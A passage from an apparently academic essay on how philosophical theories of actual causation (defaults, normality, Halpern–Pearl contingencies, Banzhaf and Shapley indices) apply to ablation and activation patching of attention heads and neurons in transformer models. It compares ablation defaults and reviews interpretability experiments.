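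Hitchcock's rule is less helpful for the five heads A to E, which contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.1 and produce a "yes" when the total exceeds 6.05. Each head's default is zero. If "no" is the default output, silencing E still leaves a deviant "yes", so the Halpern–Pearl definition applies and E qualifies as a cause, as before. If "yes" is the default output, the network is self-contained and silencing any single head doesn't change the result, so none of the five is a cause, including A, the largest contributor.

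Hitchcock discusses a similar problem that a referee raised. Two bodyguards each add enough antidote to neutralize real poison, but under the rule, neither counts as having saved the victim. He replies that people are less sure about this case, and that only the first antidote to reach the coffee neutralizes the poison. That reply doesn't apply to two heads in the same layer, because neither acts first.

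Halpern's 2008 account ranks whole states, but it builds the ranking from default statements such as "doctors do not typically treat patients they are not assigned to". Suppose one doctor is assigned to a patient and forgets to treat him, and ninety-nine other doctors don't treat him either. Halpern gives this state rank 2, where higher ranks are less normal. The state in which the assigned doctor treats the patient has rank 1, and a state in which another doctor does so has rank 3, so only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause under the normality threshold. Normal behavior for a doctor here depends on the assignment, and normal behavior for an attention head similarly depends on the prompt, which a single number per head can't express.

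### Five kinds of ablation as defaults

Changing the default can completely change the list of causes. For the table below, suppose that the contributions of heads A to E average 3.8, 1, 2, −1.5 and 0 over some dataset, and that a contrasting prompt reverses the sign of every contribution. The output changes if the replacements remove at least 4.05.

| Default | Removed by replacing A, B, C, D, E | Minimal sets |
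|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.1 | AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BDE |
| Dataset mean | 0.2, 2, 0, 2.5, 0.1 | BD |
| Contrasting prompt | 8, 6, 4, 2, 0.2 | A, B, CD, CE |

When the default is the dataset mean, A belongs to no minimal set, because it does almost the same thing on every prompt. When the default comes from the contrasting prompt, A and B are each but-for causes. Only the dataset mean excludes E, and that depends on the numbers in this example. If B averaged 1.5 instead of 1, replacing B and D would remove only 4.0, and adding E would complete a minimal set.

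**Zero ablation** compares a component's activity with an activity of zero. One argument for it is that heads add their outputs to the residual stream. Hitchcock takes an object's default velocity to be its previous velocity. We could likewise take the stream's default to be its state before a head writes to it, which is the state it keeps if the head outputs zero. But later layers were trained on a stream that contains what the earlier heads usually write. If a head always writes roughly the same vector, zeroing it may disturb every component that relies on that vector. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that zero ablation often gives noisy results for this kind of reason.

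Mueller notes that researchers generally consider zero ablation principled only when a unit's default value is zero, as in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Setting a usually inactive feature to zero therefore compares its presence with its ordinary absence. Fischer points out in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement* that a working smoke detector is usually silent but a living person is usually breathing, so inactivity isn't always the normal state. It is normal for a sparse feature, but not for a neuron or head that is active on nearly every prompt.

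**Mean ablation** replaces a component's output with its mean over a dataset. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes whatever is particular to this prompt, which is reasonable if a researcher wants to know what the component did here beyond what it always does. But it misses constant contributions. C in the table contributes 2 on average and 2 on this prompt, so replacing its output with the mean changes nothing. The mean may also be a value that the component never takes.

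The result also depends on which dataset is used to compute the mean. Mueller describes averaging over general text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) averages over corrupted prompts, separately for each position in the text. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts models to languages with little training data, uses the mean in the source language. A head that does the same thing on every prompt of a task will seem inactive when compared with the task's own mean, but active when compared with the mean over general text.

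Using means as defaults also conflicts with Hitchcock's principle that default inputs should produce a default output. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is 2 on half of all prompts and −2 on the rest. Its mean input is 0, which produces an output of 0. But its mean output is 1, because it outputs 2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest.

Resampling replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a randomly chosen prompt, so the new value is one the component has actually produced. However, whether the component counts as a cause of a particular output can depend on which prompt is drawn, so a single draw is weak evidence. The new value also carries information about the other prompt, so it may push the model towards a different answer as well as remove support for the original one.

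**The value on a matched prompt.** Activation patching between "The managers" and "The manager" uses this default. The prompts differ in one respect, so any change in the output comes from that difference. If all the replacement values come from the same run, they satisfy Hitchcock's principle, because the network computed each of them from the ones before it. This default works well for explaining why the model produced "is" rather than "are", but it can miss other components that the output required. For example, a component that detects that a verb comes next may behave identically on both prompts and so appear to do nothing. Matched values can also support the opposite answer, which exaggerates a component's importance. This is why the amounts in the table's last row are twice those in the first.

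**An optimized constant.** Li and Janson proposed replacing a component's output with the constant that least harms the model's performance. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's mean output over the task dataset and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce the model's prediction error on the task. This takes up to 1,000 steps, ending early if the error stops improving. The resulting constant represents the best the component could do without seeing the prompt, so any remaining harm comes from losing information that no constant could supply.

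Optimized constants therefore guard against overstating a component's importance. But they also make a test for actual causation less likely to find a cause, because the optimizer selects values that preserve correct answers. A constant might even help the model more than the component did. Since *MIB* optimizes each constant with the rest of the network intact, the constants may work badly when an experimenter inserts many of them at once.

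### Experiments that compare ablations

The choice of default value sometimes matters little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were set to zero and by 36.3% when they were set to their means, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of questions. Ablating five random heads lowered performance by about 6%.

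*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also reached the same conclusions with zeros as with means. It studied six tasks in five models, extracting for each task a circuit, the set of components that seem responsible for it. When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit did. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with the other.

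The choice of default affects results more when researchers replace most of the network. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests circuits by giving every connection outside them its activation from a corrupted prompt. When it used mean activations instead, circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper finds this pattern consistent with results becoming more sensitive to the default as experimenters ablate more connections.

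*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that whether circuits did better on the band of inputs they came from depended on the type of ablation. With resampled activations, they did slightly better, and the advantage was statistically significant in every model. With means, it was not significant in any model. With zeros, it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialization. The result with zeros supports this only weakly, because zeroing individual connections left the larger models with at most 0.5% accuracy, too little for an advantage to show. The result with means is stronger evidence, because the circuits kept between 14% and 68% accuracy.

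An experimenter who chooses zero as the default value can still zero the wrong quantity. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code for GPT-2 small, which set a slice of the attention block's output to zero. The block has already mixed its heads together by that stage, so the slice contains a bit of every head. Huang compared this method with zeroing each head before the mixing, on a task where the model sees four words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. The two methods' scores for the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

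Using the correct method, Huang picked the top five heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. Huang measured log-probability because an ablation can have an effect without changing accuracy. For example, the model scored 0.0% on a comparison task in arithmetic, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there.

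The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is weaker. They mattered somewhat more for copying than for arithmetic, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and the evidence for it was weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where a disturbance can spread to all later layers, so general disruption could explain part of the effect. Huang acknowledges that the model never saw an exact zero in training and that the study did not try means or resampled values. The controls therefore show that these heads matter compared with zero output, but may not show that they matter compared with their usual activity.

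### Are defaults necessary?

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue that causal models don't need defaults if people choose their variables well. In one example, flowers die because nobody watered them. They would have lived if the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, yet only the gardener's omission seems to be a cause. Blanchard and Schaffer would leave the Queen out of the model, because they say a model should contain only possibilities that we take seriously. They also object that defaults are close to a "free parameter" that lets theorists produce whatever verdict they like, and they attribute the influence of norms on people's causal judgments to bias.

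Fischer accepts that well-chosen models can deal with pairs of cases that share the same equations, but he replies that what we take seriously depends on what we consider normal. Someone who believed that watering was the Queen's job would include her and leave out the gardener, so the model itself would be biased. Fischer would rather keep such judgments in the defaults, so that people who disagree about a cause can share a model and see what they disagree about.

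This reply is even stronger for neural networks. Once researchers decide to study heads, the architecture determines the variables, so they can't leave one out as they might leave out the Queen. They could exclude some values as too far-fetched, such as a contribution of −3.95 from E. But if they narrow each head to a single serious alternative, they have in effect chosen a default. The point about bias matters less, since a theory of attention heads doesn't have to match how people talk about causes in cases like the gardener's. The complaint about a free parameter is harder to answer, because the same circuit can pass a test with one replacement value and score zero with another.

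Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, attacks Halpern's 2008 account more directly. He argues that its normality rankings are unclear, that they predict conflicting intuitions in cases where people's judgments are firm, and that they face counterexamples. The second objection has little force for attention heads, because few people have firm judgments about them, but the first is as much a problem for attention heads as for anything else. Nappo concludes that structural equations are useful for representing causal structure but can't supply a complete theory of what caused what. An interpretability researcher could accept that and report only how the output responds to each change, though this would mean giving up on identifying actual causes.

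The most serious difficulty for networks is that their components have no natural resting state. Hitchcock's defaults are mostly states that persist unless something disturbs them, but a transformer recomputes every activation on each forward pass. Even when a neuron receives no input, its output depends on its bias, a learned constant that need not be zero.

One reply is to state the comparison explicitly. "A contributed 4 rather than 0" and "A contributed 4 rather than 3.8" are different claims, and an experimenter can test both. Hitchcock suggests that such contrasts matter for variables with many values, although he doesn't offer a full account. This reply works, but it gives an output a separate list of causes for each default, and A can be on one list and missing from another.

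### Which other components change

A default settles what value the candidate or any other component takes when an experimenter changes it, but not which of the other components should change. If zero is every head's default, there are 16 ways to silence some, all or none of the heads other than E. E is pivotal in two of them, one with A silent and one with B and D silent. Choosing zero gives no reason to accept or reject either. The earlier calculation with 50 companions also gave each component only one alternative value and still produced about 200 billion minimal sets containing a tiny contributor.

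*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* shows that the same heads, with the same default value, can look unimportant in one contingency and nearly as useful as the circuit in another. It zeroed a chosen group of heads while leaving the rest alone, then zeroed the rest and kept only the group. In its 1-billion-parameter Llama model, zeroing the circuit's heads reduced accuracy by 34.6%, while zeroing a comparison group labelled "near-zero" reduced it by only 3.8%. But when each group was the only one left active, the comparison group preserved 43.9% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 56.7% for the circuit. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the comparison group did better than the circuit on several languages. The paper suggests that the remaining heads may be redundant, or that zeroing the others removes interference.

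## Measuring how often a component matters across contingencies

The Halpern–Pearl definitions require only one permitted contingency in which a component makes a difference, and a large network has so many permitted contingencies that nearly every component meets this requirement. We can instead measure the share of permitted contingencies in which a component makes a difference. A component that matters only after a very particular set of ablations then scores close to zero.

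We again assume that zero is the only alternative value for heads A to E. When we test one head, the other four have 2⁴ = 16 on-off settings. The head is pivotal in a setting if the output is "yes" with the head on and "no" with it off. B contributes 3, and the output changes once a total of 4.05 is removed, so B is pivotal when silencing other heads has removed at least 1.05 but less than 4.05. This happens for six sets of silenced heads: {A}, {C}, {C, D}, {C, E}, {D, E} and {C, D, E}.

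| Head | Contribution | Pivotal settings out of 16 | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 1/2 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 1/2 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| E | 0.1 | 2 | 1/2 |

The degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest contingency, so it gives all five heads the same score. The count puts A well ahead, but D ties with E despite contributing ten times as much. This tie is a coincidence of having so few heads, since the four others in each case can produce only a few distinct totals.

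The tie disappears in the larger example, where a candidate contributing 0.001 had 50 companions. The candidate is pivotal in about 200 billion of the 2⁵⁰ settings, or about one in 5,700. A companion that contributes 0.5 is pivotal in nearly 9% of settings, about 500 times as often, so the shares are almost proportional to the contributions. The degree of responsibility, by contrast, was at least 1/17 for the candidate and 1/15 for the largest companions.

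Heads A to E all have shares above zero, so shortening the list of causes still requires a cut-off. The count must also separate ablations that change a "yes" into a "no" from those that change a "no" into a "yes". Head F contributes −1, so ablating it can change a "no" into a "yes". If both kinds of change were counted together, F would be counted as supporting "yes" even though it contributes against it.

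### The Banzhaf and Shapley indices

Researchers who study voting power use the same count. A voter's Banzhaf index is the share of the other voters' possible vote combinations in which that voter decides the result. For heads A to E, it is 62.5%, 37.5%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. People often rescale these figures to add up to 100%.

The Shapley index is based on orders instead of settings. Suppose we ablate the five heads one at a time in a random order and credit the head whose removal changes the output. Of the 120 possible orders, A gets the credit in 50, B in 30, C in 20, and D and E in 10 each. These shares are 41.7%, 25%, 16.7%, 8.3% and 8.3%, which happen to match the rescaled Banzhaf figures.

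In the earlier example with minimal sets {1, 3} and {2, 3}, all three players had a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Both indices break this tie in favour of player 3, who belongs to both sets, but they give different values. Player 3 is pivotal in three of the four settings of the other players, and players 1 and 2 are each pivotal in one, so player 3's rescaled Banzhaf index is 3/5. The player's Shapley index is 2/3.

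An exact count for one head in GPT-2 small would cover 2¹⁴³ settings of the other heads, or about 10⁴³. Sampling works for components that matter often. If a component is pivotal in 10% of all settings, an estimate from 10,000 random settings would usually be within 0.6 percentage points of that share. But the candidate that contributes 0.001 would be pivotal in fewer than two of the 10,000, on average. Small groups don't require sampling. Yavuz ran all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons, and a table of those results gives each neuron's exact share over the 2,048 settings of the other eleven.

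### Causal head gating

Attention heads in real models change roles depending on which other heads are active. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the gates by gradient descent so that the model predicted a task's text as well as possible. This opens the gates of heads that help and closes the gates of heads that hurt, but it doesn't push the gates of irrelevant heads in either direction.

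To identify the irrelevant heads, they fitted all the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure to open and once with a slight pressure to close. They call a head *facilitating* if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, *interfering* if its gate stays closed despite the pressure to open, and *irrelevant* if its gate follows the pressure both times.

They applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on syntax, commonsense and mathematics problems, using ten random seeds for each model and task. They then switched individual heads on and off, and the results matched the labels. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, removing interfering heads made it more probable, and removing irrelevant heads changed little.

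Across the tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of the ten runs, but few had the same role in all ten. The ranges below cover the four models, and a head counts as facilitating if it scored at least 0.5.

| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
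| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

In syntax, more than half of the heads in each model also interfered in at least one run, and at most 0.2% interfered in every run. The percentages of heads that facilitated at least once and that interfered at least once add up to more than 100, so at least 19% of the heads in each model must have scored as both at some point. In mathematics, between 13.8% and 47.2% of heads interfered at least once, and at most 1.3% interfered in every run.

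Some of the gap between the two columns would arise by chance. In syntax, 25.6% of heads were facilitating on average. If they had been the same heads in every run, both columns would show about 25.6%. If they had been an independent random sample in each run, about 95% of heads would have been facilitating at least once and practically none every time. In fact, about 70% were facilitating at least once, so the heads' roles are partly consistent across runs. In mathematics, a larger share of heads were facilitating every time. The average share was also higher (52.6%), which Nam and colleagues think is probably because the task is more complex.

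Each fitted set of gates resembles a contingency, because it is a setting of the other heads that reveals a candidate's role. Requiring a head to be facilitating in at least one run is therefore close to the Halpern–Pearl requirement that the output depend on the candidate under some contingency. Nam and colleagues used the same lenient standard when they compared their scores with heads identified by activation patching. They took each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs, because a head can look irrelevant in one sufficient circuit and essential in another.

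The experiment is evidence that "at least one" is a permissive standard, but it does not test actual causation. The gates reflect average performance on a whole dataset, and a head that helps on average may have made no difference to a particular answer. The fit measures the probability of the correct text, but actual causation requires a yes-or-no outcome. The fit also favors gates that make the model perform well, so the ten runs are not a random sample of contingencies. A direct test would fix one prompt and one outcome, sample many settings of the other heads, and count how often each head is pivotal.

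### Several circuits for one behaviour

The same freedom exists in searches for whole circuits. To find the two nearly separate subnetworks in GPT-2 described earlier, Chen and colleagues penalized their search for reusing connections it had already selected. The overlap of 4.1% was close to what chance would produce. When they continued to 20 subnetworks, the set of connections used by at least one kept growing, and the set used by all kept shrinking. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ones. But how often a connection appears among the 20 is a poor measure of its importance, because the penalty steers the search away from connections it would otherwise choose again.

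Yavuz's experiment involved no such penalty. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting all twelve neurons reversed the answer, at least two minimal sets with no neuron in common could each reverse it. This was true in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact split deserves little weight. An additive model does predict more such cases at small margins, since more sets of neurons can then remove enough of the margin to reverse the answer.

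*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* collects similar findings. Exhaustive searches of small networks trained on logical functions found several error-free circuits in the same network. In Llama-2 7B, several pathways produce the answer in parallel during step-by-step reasoning.

A count over contingencies describes only one prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next, while circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks were more consistent. A neuron's pivotal share could therefore be large on one prompt and zero on another.

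### Weighting contingencies by how normal they are

A plain count treats every setting as equally relevant. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, give more weight to normal ones. Their aim was to explain how people judge causes. They suggest that people imagine alternatives at random, picking normal ones more often. If the candidate C is absent from the imagined case, people check whether the outcome would have failed with everything else as it was. If C is present, they check whether the outcome would still have occurred had other things varied. This gives a causal strength of

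P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency.

Suppose a player wins only if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than 2, and both happen. The coin was necessary for the win, so its necessity is 1. Its sufficiency is the chance that the dice total more than 2, which is 35/36. Its strength is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 35/36, or about 0.99. If the dice must total more than 11, that chance drops to 1/36 and the coin's strength falls to about 0.51. In an earlier experiment, people were less inclined to credit the coin when the dice roll was unlikely.

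If either heads or a good roll is enough and both occur, the coin's necessity is 0 and its sufficiency is 1, so its strength is the probability of heads. The formula therefore predicts that when another event would have been enough, the more abnormal an event is, the less it seems like a cause. Icard and colleagues confirmed this in two experiments. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, later found robust evidence for a related prediction, that the effect of one factor's norm violation depends on whether another factor also violates a norm. Their studies had 1,000 participants for moral norms and 3,000 for norms of proper functioning, which are more relevant to machinery.

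Icard and colleagues leave open how to measure sufficiency in larger systems, and the choice matters for attention heads. Each of the five heads has necessity 0, because ablating any one of them leaves the output unchanged. If sufficiency is the chance of "yes" with the candidate on and the others set at random, the heads score 11/16, 9/16, 8/16, 7/16 and 7/16. But a sixth head connected to nothing would score 6/16, almost as much as E, because the output is often "yes" anyway. The paper's other option is to take only the settings where the candidate is off and the output is "no", and measure how often switching the candidate on changes the output to "yes". A then scores 10/15, E scores 2/11 and the disconnected head scores 0. The two options agree in the two-cause cases used in the experiments, but only the second gives a head no credit for outputs that would have been "yes" without it.

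Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, also use probabilities, to replace Halpern and Hitchcock's qualitative ordering. They score a cause by multiplying the probability that the outcome would not occur without it by the probability that the cause would be absent. They hold relevant parts of the actual story fixed and use a separate set of probabilities to represent how things ought to happen. In their version of the pen story, the assistant takes a pen with probability 0.8, so the assistant scores 0.2. The professor scores close to 1 because faculty members ought not to take pens.

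They argue that looking only at the best witness can badly understate a cause. In one contest, you win a car if a ten-sided die lands on 1. Otherwise you throw up to 100 more times and win only if none of those throws is a 1. Your first throw is a 1, so you win. That throw plainly caused the win, since your chance of winning any other way was less than 1 in 30,000. But even the likeliest way of losing, a 1 on the second throw, has a probability of only 0.09. The normality threshold rules out every losing sequence, because each contains an improbable 1. Adding the probabilities of all the losing sequences gives the first throw a score of about 0.9.

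The same approach improves on the earlier ranking of the five heads, which used invented frequencies for how often different heads are silent together. A and D tied for first in that ranking because their best witness occurred on 5% of inputs. Adding up the frequencies of all of a head's witnesses breaks the tie, with A scoring 6.11%, D 5.01%, C 5.00%, B 4.11% and E 0.02%. E is still far behind, and B, the second-largest contributor, still ranks fourth because the score depends on which heads tend to go silent together.

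### Regions where a variable makes no difference

*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem of too many causes in robotics. In its example, a pusher at position 49 moves two units to the right and pushes a block from 50 to 52. An obstacle stands behind them at position 20. If the obstacle had been directly in front of the block, the push would have failed, so the obstacle's position is a but-for cause of the push's success. The same reasoning applies to every other object in the room, and to an obstacle three million metres away.

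Their definition divides the possible states into regions, each labelled with the variables that matter there. Changing any other variable must leave the outcome the same, as long as the new state is in the same region. Only the labelled variables can be causes. To avoid labelling every variable, the definition minimizes the sum of each region's number of states times its number of labelled variables.

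They tried this on a small version with 12 states, in which an obstacle can block a moving object. The obstacle counted as a cause only in the two states where it stood directly in the way. A similar division would help with an inactive neuron that could have changed the output only by firing at 8.1, because an obstacle that is out of the way could also have changed the outcome only by being somewhere quite different.

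Trying every division works only for tiny examples, so Chuck and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the relevant variables in each state. A second network predicted the outcome from those variables alone. Training rewarded choosing few variables and predicting accurately. In a simulated pushing task, the method misidentified causes 13% of the time, compared with 22% for the best of three alternatives. In a simplified version of the game Breakout, the figures were 3.6% and 10%. The method also had the lowest error in all seven artificial test systems, though in one with 20-dimensional variables the margin was negligible (7.7% against 8.0%). Without careful tuning, the method could label everything a cause, or nothing.

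The definition treats all states as equally likely, which could make the inactive neuron count as a cause again. Suppose the neuron's activation can be anything from 0 to 100 while the heads stay as they are. The output is "no" for about 92% of that range. The division that needs the fewest labels across states then treats "no" as the ordinary case, where the neuron needs no label, and lists the neuron as relevant in the smaller "yes" region. This makes the neuron's inactivity a cause, even if its activation has never exceeded 1 on any real input. Weighting states by their probability would fix this, but Chuck and colleagues leave that to future work. They also mention a stricter test of necessity, in which changing a cause must alter the outcome in at least a chosen percentage of states.

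### An average instead of a search

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) turns the modified Halpern–Pearl definition itself into an average. Its example is a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. If she were a man, she would fail the credit check, and if her credit were good, the bank would still not check it, so neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause. But if we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a check and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is a cause under the modified definition. Her credit is not a cause, because she would still be rejected if we changed it, whatever other facts we held fixed.

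To score a candidate, the method randomly picks a group of variables that includes the candidate, a set of other variables to freeze, and alternative values for the group. It runs the model once with the group at its actual values and once with the alternatives, and records whether the outcome occurred in the first run but not in the second. The score is the average over many draws.

They also tested a less rigid bank that checks 20% of women and 90% of men and makes occasional exceptions. Alice's gender scored 0.263 and her credit 0.199. Without freezing, gender scored 0.210 and credit 0.240, which wrongly ranks credit above gender.

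In a benchmark by Urbaniak and colleagues, exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables. Within an hour, sampling could handle between 73 and 145 variables, and it correctly identified more than 85% of causes up to about 60 variables. They also prove that, for suitable sampling distributions, a candidate's score is positive exactly when the candidate is a cause under the modified definition.

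The five heads' scores depend heavily on the distribution used. If the sampler changes one head at a time, every score is zero. If it draws only pairs, the output changes for all four pairs containing A, two each for B and C, and one each for D and E. If it draws every possible group equally often, A scores 15/16 and E 11/16. A sixth head connected to nothing would score 10/16, because it gets credit whenever the rest of its group changes the output. Urbaniak and colleagues recommend checking whether a ranking is stable as the permitted group size grows. Here, allowing larger groups gives the unconnected head nearly the same score as E, which contributes a little.

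### Dependence on the sampling distribution

An average over contingencies can be low even for a mechanism that undoubtedly operated. Suppose ten heads are on, and the network's answer fails if any one of them is off. Each head is then a but-for cause with the highest possible degree of responsibility. But if we set the other nine at random, a head is pivotal only when all nine are on, which happens in one setting out of 512. Now suppose instead that any one of the ten heads is enough. A head is then pivotal only when the other nine are all off, which is also one setting out of 512. Each head therefore has a Banzhaf index of 1/512 and a Shapley index of 1/10 in both cases, so neither index can distinguish heads that are all required from heads that are each sufficient.

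Silencing fewer heads distinguishes an indispensable head from an interchangeable one. If each of the other heads is silenced with a probability of 5%, an indispensable head is pivotal 63% of the time and an interchangeable one about twice in a trillion trials. But a low ablation rate misses redundant causes, as the but-for test does. A researcher could report shares at several ablation rates, but each component would then have several scores instead of one.

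A high ablation rate also makes the shares uninformative when the outcome is fragile. Suppose that, in the example with 50 companions, removing 5 is enough to change the output. Silencing a random half of the components preserves the "yes" in only about one setting in 2,000, so components are rarely pivotal. Silencing a fifth of them removes 5 on average and makes the shares informative again. The right rate depends on the margin, which varies from prompt to prompt.

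Sampling can also miss a mechanism entirely. If 20 heads are all indispensable, each is pivotal in only one of the 524,288 settings of the other heads, and a sample of 10,000 random settings would miss that one 98% of the time. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that a revealing setting can be lost among irrelevant ones, and that finding a rare dependence by sampling may take as long as an exhaustive search. They reply that rarity should sometimes lower a score. Suppose a match dropped far from a petrol station sets fire to a passing squirrel's tail, and the squirrel runs to the pumps. Whoever dropped the match seems less responsible than someone who dropped one beside a pump. This example supports discounting causes that worked through a fluke, but the indispensable heads involve no fluke. They score low only because the sampler keeps switching off heads that were on.

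The replacement values matter as much as the choice of settings. Yavuz also tested a small Qwen3 model on questions about capital cities and selected twelve neurons whose ablation had large effects. Setting all twelve to zero reduced the margin of the correct answer by 27%, but giving them their values from other capital questions barely changed it. Their activations typically varied by about 0.12 around a magnitude of about 2.5, whichever city the question was about. A count that used zeros would therefore mostly measure the effect of removing a nearly constant signal. It could rank these neurons highly for an answer such as "Paris" even though they seem to carry no information about Paris.

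## Testing whether an altered activation is one the network would produce

The neurons that Yavuz tested on questions about capital cities have activations that barely vary from one question to the next. Setting them to zero therefore gives the later layers an input that such questions never produce, and the answer may change for that reason alone. One way to restrict the definition is to allow only contingencies whose activations are on-distribution, meaning that they resemble those the network produces without intervention on a stated set of inputs. This rule requires a test for resemblance, and the result depends on how much of the network the test covers.

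### One value, a whole layer or an entire run

The simplest test compares each altered value with the values that component has taken before. Suppose head E's contribution has ranged from 0 to 0.3 over a large set of prompts. The test rejects changing it to −3.95, the witness that made E a but-for cause. But it accepts zero, so E still belongs to a minimal set with A if A's contribution is sometimes zero too.

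A network may produce each of several values but never produce them together. Suppose heads A and B perform the same function, and their contributions add up to 7 on every prompt. On some prompts A contributes 7 and B contributes 0, and on others the reverse, so they never both contribute 0. Ablating both is one of the six minimal sets, and it passes a test that checks each value separately.

To catch such cases, an experimenter has to compare the joint state of a layer with joint states the network has produced. Looking up each state in a record of past ones isn't practical, because a layer of 12 heads has a trillion possible states even if we distinguish only ten levels of activity per head. A joint test therefore has to make assumptions about the shape of the natural region.

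The most demanding test is whether any prompt would produce the entire forward pass. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) made this test possible. It proves that, with probability one, different prompts give a transformer different hidden states, and it presents an algorithm that recovers the exact text from those states. The algorithm tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position.

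In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) applied the algorithm to steered activations, which are made by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. In three small models, the algorithm recovered the prompts from unaltered activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. They also proved that, under their assumptions, a steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching one that a prompt produces. Only finitely many prompts fit into a model's context window, so their activations are finitely many points in a continuous space, and a shifted point practically never lands on another. Even if the vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the activation at the next token almost surely won't match.

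The proof covers steering, but the same reasoning suggests that most ablations would also fail an exact test. Such a test is too strict, because it would reject a shift of one part in a billion along with a contribution of −3.95. Mishra and colleagues do not settle how close steered activations come to natural ones. An exact test also defeats the purpose of a contingency, which is to let the experimenter freeze some components while changing others. An altered run can pass only if all its activations match those of some other prompt, which amounts to running that prompt. Practical tests therefore check for approximate resemblance, usually in one layer or at one position in the text.

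### Mixing two natural states

Activation patching takes every value from a real run, yet the result can still be unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this first for a circle. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and its activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one natural state is at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). If we take the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, we get (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

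√(r² + r²) = √2 × r.

The mixture is about 41% farther from the disc's center than any natural state can be. Many other mixtures stay inside the disc, since a mixture with coordinates u₁ and v₂ falls outside only if u₁² + v₂² > r².

They also prove a general version. Take any list of values, one per coordinate, each of which occurs in some natural state. Start from a natural state that has the first value, patch in the second value from another natural state, and continue through the list. If patching never left the natural region, the resulting state would lie inside it, so the region would have to contain every combination of values that its coordinates take. The only convex regions (those without dents or holes) that meet this condition are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, which rules out discs, ellipses and tilted boxes. A and B don't meet it either, because their contributions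 can't vary independently.

The modified definition may seem safe from this problem, because its contingencies only hold components at their actual values. But changing one component while the others keep their actual values is itself a way of mixing states. In an example from Grant and colleagues, the output depends on the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so the two cancel. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. If we patch only h₂ from the second input into the first, we get (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1. The value of h₂ is therefore a but-for cause of the positive output, although h₁ and h₂ together contribute nothing on any natural input. All four values are ordinary, and three are the actual ones. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, but partial cancellation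 would distort the test in the same way, by less.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations in Llama-based language models. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations under two conditions. A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with an approximation built from its features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in a layer seem to encode a variable, then swaps the values along those directions between two inputs. They compared altered and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one sample must move to match the other. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from a natural sample than a second natural sample was. This shows that divergence is common, but they stress that it doesn't make the methods invalid.

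### Harmless and pernicious divergence

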